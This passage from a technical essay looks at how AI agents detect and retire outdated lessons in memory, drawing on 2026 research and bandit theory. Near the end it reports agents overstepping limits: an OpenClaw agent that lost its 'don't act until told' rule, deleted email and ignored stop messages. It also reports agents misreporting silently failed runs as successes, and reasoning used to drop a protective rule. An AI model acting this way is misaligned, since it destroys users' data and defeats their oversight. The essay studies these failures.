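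$$O_n=\frac{O_{n-1}+\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{p_1(x_n)}{p_0(x_n)}.$$

For example, suppose the alarm level is 90%, the success rates are the same as before, and the lesson has had a long run of successes. A lesson about a web page that changes often might have $\rho=1/20$, and three failures in a row would set off the alarm. For a lesson about a stable file format, $\rho$ might be $1/1000$, and six failures in a row would be needed.

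If the prior $\rho$ is too high, the agent retires sound lessons after a little bad luck, and if it's too low, the agent keeps stale lessons despite enough evidence to retire them. An operator could estimate $\rho$ from how often the agent retired similar lessons in the past, but that record omits stale lessons that nobody noticed and includes sound ones that the agent retired by mistake. The rate can also change, for instance when a supplier switches from yearly to weekly releases.

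### TEPA: revoking a record when its results turn

Some memory systems use a much simpler score, the share of all past uses that succeeded. *BrainMem* (2026), a memory for agents that plan physical tasks, combines that share with a bonus for frequent success:

$$\text{utility}=0.7\,\frac{N_{\text{success}}}{N_{\text{total}}}+0.3\,\min\left(\frac{N_{\text{success}}}{10},1\right).$$

When the store has too many guidelines, it deletes the ones with the lowest utility. A guideline that has worked 20 times would have to fail 13 times in a row before it ranked below a new one that had worked once. The bonus never shrinks, so the better a guideline's past record, the longer it can stay in the store after it stops working.

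*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that adds a rule about recent results. The system stores each piece of evidence under a key, which identifies its subject, with a value, which is the current claim. The deployment note could have the key "login for deploying the web service" and the value "old option." Each record also contains a count of supporting evidence $s$, a count of conflicting evidence $f$, a state and its creation time. New evidence under the same key raises $s$ if its value matches the record's and $f$ if it doesn't.

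From the two counts, TEPA computes a Beta-Bernoulli score:

$$q=\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

This is the expected success rate if every rate from 0 to 1 is considered equally likely at the start. A record with no evidence scores 0.5.

Records have three states. After three supporting observations, a candidate becomes a *hypothesis*, which the agent can't yet retrieve. It becomes *active*, and available for retrieval, when $q$ reaches 0.6 or when it passes a set of trials. TEPA changes an active record to *revoked* if either of these holds:

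- $q$ is below 0.3 after at least five observations.
- The recent success rate is below 0.34, with at least three recent outcomes under that key.

A revoked record goes into an archive, and new evidence can promote another record under the same key.

When an established lesson stops working, it usually triggers the rule about recent outcomes long before its score falls below the threshold. After 20 successes, $f$ straight failures give a score of $21/(22+f)$. The score is exactly 0.3 after 48 failures, so falling below the threshold takes 49, or almost a year of weekly use. If the recent window contains three outcomes, two straight failures are enough to trigger the rule, because one success in three is 0.33.

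Such a short window would be risky for a lesson that sometimes fails by chance. If a sound lesson succeeds 90% of the time and each failure counts as a conflict, two failures in three consecutive uses will occur about once every 63 uses. CUSUM with the threshold above would average at least 1,000 uses between false alarms. TEPA's tests of changing tools don't show this risk because they use deterministic programs in place of a language model, so a correct choice doesn't fail by chance.

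Zhou and colleagues compare TEPA with three simpler policies: append-only memory, which keeps every record active; last-write-wins, which keeps only the newest value under each key; and a no-memory baseline, which retrieves nothing. The first three rows of the table give success rates while the old answers are fully reversed, and the last row gives the share of answers that contain the correct text.

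| Setting | Append-only | Last-write-wins | No memory | TEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool changes | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.309 | 0.950 |
| Tool changes with real files | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.298 | 0.950 |
| Changes in user preferences | 0.138 | not given | 0.837 | 0.872 |
| Updated facts (MemoryAgentBench) | 0.583 | 0.890 | not given | 0.890 |

In the simulated setting, each of 50 runs had 160 tasks in four phases: a stable phase, a light change, a full reversal and a return to the original state. The memory system received no information about which tool the program currently accepted. TEPA failed an average of two of the 40 tasks in the reversal phase, mostly in the first few attempts, before it had enough contrary evidence. Without revocation, its success rate fell to 21.1%. A policy that cleared the whole memory after a failure reached 79.6%, so revoking only the contradicted key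 also helped.

The results were nearly the same in the setting with real files, where the agent read CSV and JSON files with real software libraries and the accepted library changed only for CSV.

Last-write-wins did as badly as append-only memory in both tool settings because it stored only values that had succeeded. After the change, the old value kept failing but stayed in memory until the agent happened to find a new value that worked. On the benchmark of updated facts, which provides the new value directly, last-write-wins did exactly as well as TEPA. If new facts arrive already labeled, an agent doesn't need TEPA's scores and states.

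For user preferences, Zhou and colleagues used a version of TEPA that tests a candidate before activating it. It succeeded 91.0% of the time over all phases, which was not statistically different from having no memory. Memory had little to add because fresh feedback in each session already determined the right answer. TEPA did avoid the damage that append-only memory caused.

TEPA also depends on good keys, which in these tests came from a fixed schema. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of the keys in the simulated setting, success during the reversal fell from 0.950 to 0.777. An agent with free-form lessons would have to decide for itself that "use the old login option" and "the default login works again" belong under the same key. TEPA also scored lower than append-only memory on questions that required combining several facts (0.040 versus 0.080) and with very long histories of facts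 (zero versus 0.350).

### When memory does worse than none

Zhou and colleagues give a condition for memory to fall below the no-memory baseline. Let $\xi$ be the probability that the agent retrieves the stale value, $\eta$ the probability that it then follows it, and $b$ the benefit that the rest of the memory still brings compared with having none. An append-only memory does worse than none if

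$$\xi\eta>b.$$

The condition explains why a stale record that is harmless in one store can do serious harm in another. If the agent would struggle without its memory, $b$ is large and it can tolerate some stale records, but if it could easily work out the answers again, $b$ is small and a few stale records can outweigh the benefit.

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured how often six language models succeeded with valid experience, outdated experience and none. The agents used small calendar, task-list and mail services, each of which could silently change one detail, such as making priority 1 the lowest priority instead of the highest. When the documentation gave the range of such a number but not its meaning, agents without experience succeeded 63% of the time. Experience with the current version raised that by 37 points to 100%, and experience with the previous version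 lowered it by 40 points to 23%. At those rates, memory would help on average as long as less than 48% of it was outdated.

The margin was much smaller in the simulated apps of Ren and Zhang, where memory added 11 points when nothing changed and subtracted about 50 after a change. On those figures, an agent does worse with memory than without it once about 18% of the notes it retrieves are stale. The value of $\eta$ was close to 1 for questions, since the agents gave the outdated answer in all 1,260 cases where they had stored that answer before the change.

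The no-memory baseline also helps show why success has fallen. If success falls equally with and without memory, the tasks have become harder. If it falls only with memory, the lessons are probably at fault. An operator could estimate the baseline by running a random sample of current tasks with the memory store empty, though a small sample gives only a rough estimate. With 20 tasks in each group and success rates of 50% and 69%, the difference is 19 points and its standard error is about 15.

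### Late, missing and shared results

All of these calculations assume a quick and correct label for every use. A coding agent may not learn whether its change was good until a reviewer looks at it three weeks later. The agent keeps using the lesson while it waits, so for a lesson used once a week, the mean delay rises from 14 weeks to 17. Provisional labels can also be wrong. If the agent counts a merged change as a success and a bug appears months later, the stale lesson behind that change will have a good record until then.

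Some failures are never labeled as failures. The services in Xu and colleagues' experiment accepted outdated requests without an error. In one case, the calendar stored a meeting without its participants because the field for them had a new name. Agents that had complete documentation reported success in 347 of the 348 failed runs in which they followed outdated experience. If a detector took its labels from those reports, the lesson's record would look almost perfect and CUSUM would stay near zero.

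Agents can get better labels by reading back what the service stored. When agents in the experiment made an outdated request and then checked the result, they corrected the error in 94 of 97 runs. Most didn't check unless told to. Xu and colleagues found that, after a change, telling agents to read back the result raised their success rate from 46% to 91% with complete documentation and from 23% to 69% with incomplete documentation. It also more than doubled the number of model calls. Reading back can't help with a lesson that produces no result, such as one about avoiding something.

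Even when a result is labeled correctly, it may not be clear which lesson is at fault, because agents usually retrieve several lessons at once and don't follow all of them. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the correct value was among the retrieved memories in 55 hard test episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. *AdMem* (2026), a memory system, lowers the score of every record retrieved for a failed action, even if the agent ignored the record or the cause was a broken tool.

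*When to Forget* (Simsek, 2026) proposes a simple counting score, Memory Worth, which is the share of successful episodes among those in which the agent retrieved a given memory. In a simulation where the program retrieved eight of 100 memories at random in each episode, the ranking by score closely matched the ranking by true usefulness after 10,000 episodes (rank correlation 0.89). But by then the program had retrieved each memory about 800 times.

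Real retrieval isn't random, and when the simulated agent retrieved useful memories mainly for hard tasks, the correlation fell to about −0.33 because failures caused by the tasks' difficulty lowered those memories' scores. Considering only the hard tasks raised it to a weak 0.14. A useless memory can also score well if it always appears alongside a useful one, and Simsek calls such a memory a hitchhiker. Simsek recommends treating a memory with few retrievals as uncertain and giving it the store's average score. The proof that the scores settle on the right values assumes that each memory's success rate stays constant, but that rate changes when a lesson goes stale.

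A more direct test is to remove one memory and see what changes. *MemCredit* (2026) applies this test to single decisions and finds that most memories have little effect on a given step, while a few account for most of the impact. A memory's apparent relevance was almost unrelated to how much it helped. Memories helped more when the agent was already failing, with an average benefit of 0.176 compared with 0.029 otherwise, so failed runs are a good place to use the test.

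Testing $K$ retrieved memories this way requires $K$ extra runs of the rest of the task, which is too slow while a user waits, as Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *DriftGuard*. They instead run the tests beforehand and train a small model to predict the results. An agent could also wait for an alarm and then test only the lessons it had retrieved in the failed runs.

Even if the tests point to one lesson, that lesson may have been too broad from the start or damaged by the kind of repeated rewriting that Zhang and colleagues studied. The agent still has to check whether anything in the world has changed before it treats the lesson as stale.

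## Checking a lesson's assumptions before it fails

A detector that relies on results can flag a lesson only after the lesson has failed, about seven times in the CUSUM example. An agent could avoid many of those failures by recording the conditions a lesson depends on and checking them before acting on it.

For the deployment note from March, the record might look like this, with invented details:

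| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Lesson | Deploy with the old login option |
| Reason | The default login fails |
| Applies to | The web service only |
| Depends on | Login service, version 4.2 |
| Last checked | March 12 |
| Evidence | Deployment log: default login rejected, old option accepted |
| Test | Log in to the staging server both ways, without deploying anything |

The version number is cheap to check, so the agent can read it before every deployment and do nothing more while it stays at 4.2. When the infrastructure team installs version 5.0 in June, the mismatch prompts the agent to run the test. The new version alone doesn't make the note stale, because most updates leave logins as they were. There are four possible results:

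- If only the old option works, the note still holds, and the agent updates the version and date.
- If both logins work, the reason for the note is gone, but following it does no harm.
- If only the default login works, the note is stale and the agent should retire it.
- If neither works, the agent should rule out an outage before looking for another method.

Some agent systems already store skills in a similar form. In *ContractSkill* (2026), a skill for using websites consists of a goal, preconditions, steps, postconditions, recovery rules and checks for when to stop. *SkillOps* (2026) uses such contracts to maintain libraries of skills, and counts missing validation as technical debt.

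A record of a lesson's assumptions doesn't help if the agent ignores it. Xu and colleagues found that outdated experience lowered an agent's success rate by 27 points compared with valid experience. Adding the service's version to the agent's memory file reduced that loss only to 20 points. It is probably safer for the surrounding software to compare the versions and run the test than to leave both to the model.

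In *SKILL.nb*, El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) attach executable checks to the steps of a stored procedure. If a check fails, the agent drops the code for that step and works from a plain-language description. They tested this on GitLab, a web platform for software projects, by freezing procedures learned on version 15.7 and reusing them on two later versions. The frozen procedures did 1.7 points worse on version 16.11, and 0.6 points better on version 18.9, than procedures learned on those versions. The other memory systems all lost about 11 points or more. *PreAct* (2026) applies the same idea to stored programs that operate a computer, checking the live screen before each action.

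GitHub's Copilot leaves the check to the model but makes it easy, since each record cites the exact lines of code to read. GitHub tested this by planting records that contradicted the code. It reports that agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the records, but gives no figures.

### SkillGuard: deciding which conditions matter

Watching everything that a lesson mentions would produce too many alarms. If the deployment note links to a wiki page, that page may move without affecting the deployment. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces SkillGuard, which separates such incidental mentions from operational ones, which a skill needs to work. SkillGuard processes written skills in four steps.

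1. It extracts mentions of the outside world. A program searches for 15 families of text patterns, such as web addresses, version numbers and environment variables. A language model adds assumptions that patterns can't easily catch, such as the expected format of a response.
2. The model writes a record $c=(t,r,v,e)$ for each mention, where $t$ is its type, $r$ its role (operational or incidental), $v$ its value and $e$ the passage it came from. A skill typically yields 15 to 40 records.
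3. SkillGuard discards the incidental records and checks the rest. If it has a list of known changes, it reports a violation when a change has a compatible type and its old value matches $v$. Otherwise it consults live sources, such as package registries and the responses of web addresses.
4. For each violation, a model receives the skill, the failed record and, where available, the old and new values, and proposes two repairs. SkillGuard accepts the first one that contains the new value and no longer contains the old one.

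Fan and colleagues built DriftBench to test it, using 880 pairs that each match a skill with either a real change or a harmless one. A language model generated the changes in 174 pairs, and the changes in another 107 came from public registries and changelogs. The other 599 pairs are controls without drift: 49 identical copies, 300 with changes in formatting, and 250 with changed values that don't matter to the skill, such as a version number in a comment.

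| Method | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing old and new text | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Probing every mentioned value | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| SkillGuard with its best model | 100% | 76% | 0% |
| Running the skill in a full environment | 100% | 100% | 0% |

SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the 599 controls. The 40% false-positive rate for simple probes probably comes from a different mix of cases. On the full benchmark, that rate would mean about 240 false alarms and a precision (the share of alarms that were right) near 26%, while the paper gives 60%. The advantage of checking only operational values is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

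Recall depends heavily on the model that extracts the records. It was 76% with Qwen3.6-Plus, between 54% and 62% with three other models, and 24% with the weakest. The 76% is based on only 42 changes, as the breakdown by type shows. The counts here were calculated from the paper's percentages.

| What changed | Cases | Detected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Version number | 4 | 4 | 4 |
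| Programming interface | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Software dependency | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Configuration | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Deprecated feature | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Data format | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Authentication | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Fan and colleagues report that SkillGuard repaired the skill in one round for 25 of the 32 changes it had detected (78%), while a model told only that the skill was stale repaired 10%. SkillGuard's repair rate across all 42 changes, including those it did not detect, was about 60%. A plain description of the change led to a repair in 12 of 20 cases, which is not significantly worse than SkillGuard's result. The benefit seems to come from telling the model what changed, regardless of the format.

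Authentication changes, the kind that affects the deployment note, were the hardest to repair. Fan and colleagues explain that these changes often require a new way of interacting with the service, whereas a moved web address requires only a new value.

SkillGuard also checked 49 real skills without a list of changes. Labels fixed beforehand marked 22 of them as drifted. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, 12 of them correctly (86% precision), and missed 10 that had drifted. The two apparent false alarms were a moved documentation page and a broken link, and a later review counted both as genuine drift. But the paper gives a moved documentation page as an example of a possibly harmless change, so careful reviewers may disagree about which mentions are operational.

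### Updating skills after a software release

SkillGuard has to detect that something changed. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead gave agents the changes and tested whether they could identify the affected instructions. It used 105 releases from 57 public software projects. For each release, two models each wrote a set of skills for the old version, and an expert chose the better set and corrected it. An agent then received the skills and the official patch, which lists every change in the code, and had to remove or revise the outdated lines without changing the rest.

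One of the releases, version 2.3.0 of the website-building tool Flask, removed a setting called `FLASK_ENV`. The skill for the old version relied on that setting in a reference table, written instructions and a script. A script that still sets `FLASK_ENV` doesn't fail at that line, because Python lets a program set environment variables that nothing reads.

Across all the releases, Duan and colleagues identified 12,217 stale lines, with a median of 92 per release. If $G$ is the set of stale lines and $R$ the set of old lines that the agent changed, the score is

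$$F_1=\frac{2\,|G\cap R|}{|G|+|R|}.$$

It falls both when the agent leaves stale lines in place and when it changes lines that were still valid.

| Model | Mean score | Runs that reached every affected file | Changed lines outside the stale set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.7% | 75.9% | 24.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 64.3% | 78.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.8% | 69.2% | 44.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 47.0% | 25.7% | 28.6% |
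| Doubao-Seed2-pro | 39.8% | 10.5% | 25.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 29.9% | 9.5% | 22.7% |

The weaker models mostly failed by missing files. MiniMax-M2.5 changed only 22.6% of the stale lines, and in a fifth of its runs it changed nothing. GPT-5.4 found the most stale lines (74.6%) but on average changed almost three times as many lines as needed. Some of those extra edits may be harmless rewording, but others are false retirements.

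On the 20 hardest releases, Duan and colleagues also told the agents which files to edit. The average score rose from 32.8% only to 45.0%, so finding the right lines within a file was still difficult. Newer models may do better, but the test gave agents the patch, which a real agent may never receive, so in that respect it was easier than ordinary maintenance. The test included only releases that had made some instructions stale, so the results don't show how often that happens.

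### Expiry dates and decay

Many systems use age as a substitute for checking. The usual method, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes it, ranks each stored item by a mixture of relevance and recency:

$$\text{score}=\alpha\cdot\text{similarity}+(1-\alpha)\,e^{-\lambda\Delta t},$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time since the agent last used the item and $\lambda$ sets the speed of decay. Suppose recency halves every 30 days. The deployment note, which the agent uses every week, never falls below 0.85, even after it goes stale in June. A sound lesson about the budget, which the agent uses once a quarter, falls to 0.12 before each use. Measuring age from the day of writing would eventually push the note down the ranking, but it would do the same to every sound lesson from March.

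A fixed expiry date has the same two problems. If a lesson goes stale the day after the agent writes it, a 28-day limit can leave it in use for four weeks. If a lesson is old but sound, the agent loses it and has to work it out again. Duan and colleagues' experiments give an idea of how much difference that makes. On ten tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 5.9 out of 10 without help and 8.7 with a set of skills. It scored almost the same, 8.6, when it read the source code instead, but used five times as many tokens.

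GitHub reduces both problems by tying Copilot's 28-day limit to validation. The 28 days may restart when Copilot has both used an entry and successfully checked it, so use alone is not supposed to keep a stale entry from expiring.

Decay can also depend on the kind of information. Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026), in *Caching for the Future*, borrow this idea from scrub jays, which recover stored worms while they are fresh and peanuts once the worms have rotted. A language model estimates how perishable each memory is, $\pi$, and how long it should stay useful, $\tau$. Its value after time $t$ is then

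$$U(t)=V e^{-\pi t/\tau}.$$

If $\tau$ is 30 days, a stable fact with $\pi=0.05$ keeps 90% of its value after 60 days, while a passing detail with $\pi=0.9$ keeps 17%. The method helped with questions about the order of events in long stories, but the gains shrank with stronger models. It did worse than other systems on a task where new facts replace old ones, the closest of these tests to staleness.

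Even a well-chosen rate describes only the average lesson of its kind. If companies replace their login services every two years on average, at a constant rate, a three-month-old note has an 88% chance of still being right. The estimate would be the same even if this company had replaced its service in June. An agent could use age to decide when to test a lesson, and use the test result to decide whether to retire it.

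Deleting a sound item can also do more harm than keeping a stale one. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) tested a program that deletes facts labeled outdated from a memory, and deliberately mislabeled some of the facts. When the labels were correct, deletion raised accuracy by 19 to 23 points across three models. With the least reliable labels, it lowered accuracy by about 18 points.

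In a separate test with Claude Haiku 4.5, Vinayaka introduced one kind of labeling error at a time. Deletion still gained 18 points when 20% of the stale facts were wrongly kept, but only about 5 when 20% of the current facts were wrongly deleted. Stale facts in this test often sat beside their replacements, so the model could still find the right answer. A stale lesson may have no replacement in the store, in which case keeping it could do much more harm.

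### Conditions nobody wrote down

The main objection to recording a lesson's conditions is that the condition that later changes is often left out. The March note, for example, omits the condition that the service must accept the old option. The agent could cite the line in the deployment script that selects that option, but the citation would still be accurate in June because the change happened in another system.

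Documentation often leaves out such conditions too. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) examined 721,320 parameters (the values a program sends with a request) in 2,501 public descriptions of web services. For 84.8% of the parameters, the description contained no rule that software could check. That figure overstates the gap, because many parameters, such as a free-text search, need no such rule. But 40.1% of the descriptions contained at least one rule written only in prose.

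Li and colleagues then sent altered requests to commercial services. All 111 requests that broke a machine-checkable rule produced an error. Of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in prose, 44 failed silently. For example, a search for people with the rank "vp" found 28,417 records, while "vice_president" found none and produced no error. The researchers disclose an affiliation with the company whose platform they used, and that platform's checker raised 110 of the 111 errors. The result is therefore mostly evidence for publishing rules in a form that software can enforce, and weaker evidence of how the services themselves behave.

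Better extraction can recover some missing conditions. When Fan and colleagues increased the number of pattern families from 7 to 15, the patterns alone found 78% of the real-world changes instead of 45%, with no additional false alarms. The added patterns matched conditions that were already in the skills but had been missed. Extraction can't recover a condition that the text doesn't imply, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that SkillGuard may miss assumptions that show up only when the skill runs.

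Testing the whole procedure covers more, because the test can fail for reasons that nobody listed. If the agent tries the old login option on the staging server and is rejected, it doesn't need to know whether the cause was a new version, a changed password rule or a closed network port. But the staging server has to resemble the real one, and some procedures, such as sending a payment, are hard to rehearse safely. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, running the full skill found every change, but they treat it as an upper bound because it requires a complete working environment.

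An agent therefore still needs to watch its results. If checks caught 55% of changes immediately, as SkillGuard did on the real skills, and CUSUM took 14 uses to catch each of the others, the average delay would fall from 14 uses to about six. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the changes that checks miss may also produce no errors, in which case watching results would miss them too.

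## When the evidence about a lesson is missing or planted

An agent can't judge a lesson by its results if following the lesson produces none. An avoidance rule keeps the agent from finding out what the avoided action would do. A protective rule, such as "take a backup before changing the database," prevents harm, so nothing happens when it works. An agent can also have plenty of false evidence, because outsiders can write the emails, web pages and support tickets it reads.

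### Why avoidance rules last

*A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* gives the example of a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and may then avoid all stove lids, even cold ones. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. A learner that drops an option after a bad result gets no more results from it, so it never corrects a mistaken bad impression. It does correct a mistaken good impression, because it keeps using the option. Denrell and March show that this biases learners against risky and unfamiliar options in particular.

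Suppose a file converter fails at random 10% of the time, and the agent writes "don't use the converter" after the first failure. The chance of 20 uses without a failure is $0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$, so after 20 occasions there is an 88% chance that the agent has abandoned the converter. If the only alternative fails 20% of the time, the agent has permanently doubled its failure rate, because it no longer uses the converter and so gets no evidence against the rule. This rule was wrong from the start, but a stale avoidance rule survives for the same reason.

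If the agent waits for two failures in a row, the chance of abandoning the converter within 20 occasions falls to 16%, but the agent tries a truly broken converter once more. Denrell and March found the same trade-off in general. Slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but the learner stays longer with options that really are poor.

The bias remains even if the learner uses the option less often instead of abandoning it. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example with an option whose payoffs have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner sees two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The final estimate averages −0.14 and is below zero for 59% of learners, because ten further results dilute a good start but only one dilutes a bad start. Ideal Bayesian learners are right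 on average, but most of them still underestimate the option under the same kind of sampling.

Language models can have this problem too. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained models on tasks that require repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs, and reports that they permanently abandoned the best option more often than they had before training. *ComplexMCP* (2026) describes models that gave up on whole tasks after a temporary tool error, GPT-5 most of all.

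Some agents make the opposite mistake of repeating tests that have already failed. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), an agent that ran machine-learning experiments tried training for 100 epochs (passes over the data) at least six times, although its instructions listed this as a failure that should not be tested again. It justified such repeats by claiming that the context was different this time. Simply telling agents to retest more would make this problem worse.

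An agent can also store no avoidance rules. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes an agent that keeps only the raw records of its tasks. When a new task resembles earlier failures, the agent can write temporary advice on what to avoid, comparing the failures with a successful run if it has one. It discards the advice afterwards. Averaged over three models and three sets of tasks, this agent succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 49% for a version that stored its lessons. However, the tasks didn't change during the experiment. If the default login failed in March but worked again by June, the record of the failure could still produce a warning in June.

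### How often to retest

The mathematics of retesting comes from bandit problems, in which a player chooses one of several options each round and sees only that option's payoff. The player has to balance using the option that looks best against trying the others. For a deployment agent, the options could be the default login and the old one.

A common solution, the upper confidence bound (UCB), gives each option a score equal to its average payoff plus a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the highest score. Ordinary UCB uses all past results, which works badly if payoffs change. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analyze two versions that forget. Sliding-window UCB uses only the last $\tau$ rounds and gives option $i$ the score

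$$\bar X_t(\tau,i)+B\sqrt{\frac{\xi\,\ln\min(t,\tau)}{N_t(\tau,i)}},$$

where $\bar X_t(\tau,i)$ is the option's average payoff in the window, $N_t(\tau,i)$ is how often the player chose it there, $B$ is the largest possible payoff and $\xi$ sets the size of the bonus.

For example, count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, with $\tau=100$ and $\xi=\tfrac12$. The old login option has worked in 90% of its uses and scores about 1.05. The default login has failed every time. With two failures in the window it scores 1.07, so the agent tries it again, but with three it scores 0.88 and the agent stops trying it. When one of those failures drops out of the window, the score rises and the agent tries again. If that attempt succeeds, the score rises to about 1.21 and the agent immediately makes further attempts. The agent therefore tries the default login about three times in every hundred uses to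 check whether it works again.

Discounted UCB replaces the window with gradual forgetting. A result from $k$ rounds ago has weight $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The weighted count for an unused option shrinks each round, so its bonus grows until the agent tries it.

Garivier and Moulines simulated 10,000 rounds in which the best of three options changed at round 3,000 and changed back at round 5,000. Ordinary UCB adapted quickly to the first change but took a very long time to return to the original option after the second. Both versions that forget old results wasted much less time. Garivier and Moulines also prove that a policy that tries an option too rarely will go a long time without detecting some changes. Over $T$ rounds, no policy can guarantee losses that grow more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, so some loss from retesting or from missed changes is unavoidable.

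An agent with a single avoidance rule can use a simpler calculation. Suppose the old login takes five minutes longer than the default one and the company plans 20 more deployments, so returning to the default login could save 100 minutes. A test takes ten minutes. If there is a 5% chance each week that somebody fixes the fault, the chance that it has been fixed after $w$ weeks is

$$P_w=1-0.95^w.$$

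After ten weeks, $P_w$ is 40%. The test then takes ten minutes and saves 40 on average, so it is worth running. It would already have been worth running in the third week, when $P_w$ reached 14%. If the test shows that the fault is still there, $P_w$ starts again from zero. Another test a week later would save only five minutes on average, so the agent should wait.

The 5% is a guess, which an operator could base on how long similar faults have lasted. It should rise at once if a release note mentions the login. The formula also assumes that the fault was real. If there is a 20% chance that the login failed in March by accident, an immediate second attempt is worth 20 minutes on average, so the agent should retry before writing any rule.

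### When a retest is unsafe

Bandit policies treat a failed attempt as a small, bounded loss. Some failures are much worse, such as a payment to the wrong account or a deleted database. If a test has a chance $r$ of causing damage that costs $H$, it is worth running only if

$$P_wS>C+rH,$$

where $S$ is the possible saving and $C$ the cost of the test. In the login example, a 1% chance of 100 hours of repairs adds 60 minutes to the cost. The test then costs 70 minutes on average and saves 40.

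An agent guaranteed to approach the best possible behavior in any computable environment has to keep trying everything. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, unless some course of action brings nearly perfect rewards forever. Real agents don't offer that guarantee, but the proof is a good reason not to retest every avoidance rule on a schedule.

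Cohen and colleagues propose that a mentor do the exploring. In the long run, their agent does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for settings where some errors are permanent. If the agent can ask a mentor and apply what it learns to similar situations, both its losses and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than the time it spends working.

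*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) suggests that an agent with no mentor available can decline to act in unfamiliar situations. For an avoidance rule, this means continuing to follow it. Plaut also proves that an agent can't always learn safely this way. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to discover where acting would help.

An agent can often run a real test without doing real damage by using a sandbox, such as the staging server or a copy of the data. Another team's logs may show whether the default login works for them. The documentation may also contain the answer, but Xu and colleagues found that agents with earlier experience of a tool searched its documentation before their first write in at most 6% of runs. Telling agents to read the documentation helped only when the instruction was next to the request and the documentation contained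 the answer. Having the surrounding software fetch the relevant page would be more reliable. If none of these is possible, the agent should ask a person who knows the system.

### Protective rules and months without an accident

Suppose an agent that manages email has to ask the user before it deletes anything. After six months, it might reason as follows:

1. The rule exists because the agent might delete an email that the user wants to keep.
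2. The agent has followed the rule for six months, and the user has lost nothing.
3. If the danger still existed, the user would have lost something by now.
4. So the danger has passed, and the agent can drop the rule.

The third premise is false because the agent asked every time before deleting emails, and the user's answers would have caught its mistakes. The premise would be plausible if the agent had been deleting emails without asking.

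Suppose 5% of the agent's proposed deletions are mistakes and asking catches 99% of them. Over 50 proposals, the chance that the user loses nothing is $(1-0.0005)^{50}\approx 97.5\%$. If the agent had stopped making mistakes, the chance would be 100%. These figures are so close that six months without a loss are almost no evidence that it has stopped. Without the rule, the chance of 50 deletions with no loss would be only 7.7%, so a clean record would be strong evidence.

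The user's answers are much better evidence. If the user refused three of the 50 proposals, the rule is still preventing mistakes. If the user refused none, the true rate of mistakes could still be about 6%, because at that rate a run of 50 approvals would happen about one time in 20. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 approvals without a refusal, and they count only if the user read the requests. For a rule about backups, the equivalent evidence is how often somebody had to restore one.

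A change in the conditions that made the rule necessary can also support retiring it. For example, the email service may now keep deleted messages for 30 days, or the company may have added another safeguard against the same loss. The agent could also run without the rule on a copy of the mailbox and let the user review its choices. The amount of evidence needed depends on the harm a mistake would cause. Asking an unnecessary question takes a few seconds of the user's time, while failing to ask a necessary one could destroy years of correspondence.

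Months without an accident can also lead an agent to keep a useless rule. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) had people draw balls from two bags with identical contents, after an uneven set of first draws made one bag seem better. The false impression didn't last when people were drawing to win money, but it showed signs of lasting when they were drawing to avoid losses. Vanlooy and colleagues suggest that people readily credit their own action when an expected harm doesn't happen. An agent would make the same mistake if it counted every month without an accident as a success for its protective rule.

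### An agent that lost its instruction to ask

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, reported that an agent had lost such a rule. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for operating autonomous agents on one's own computer. Yue had told it to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to," according to her post, which Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the software had to compact the agent's context, and by Yue's account the summary omitted the instruction.

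The agent then started deleting email and ignored several messages telling it to stop, so Yue ran to the computer to halt it. Goldman's (2026) Fortune article, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails. In either version, the agent had lost the rule rather than judged it outdated, and its weeks of good behavior in the test inbox had depended on having that rule.

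*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found the same weakness in real coding sessions. Compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as it dropped specifications of what to build. The agent can reread much of a project from disk, but a user's instruction may exist only in the conversation.

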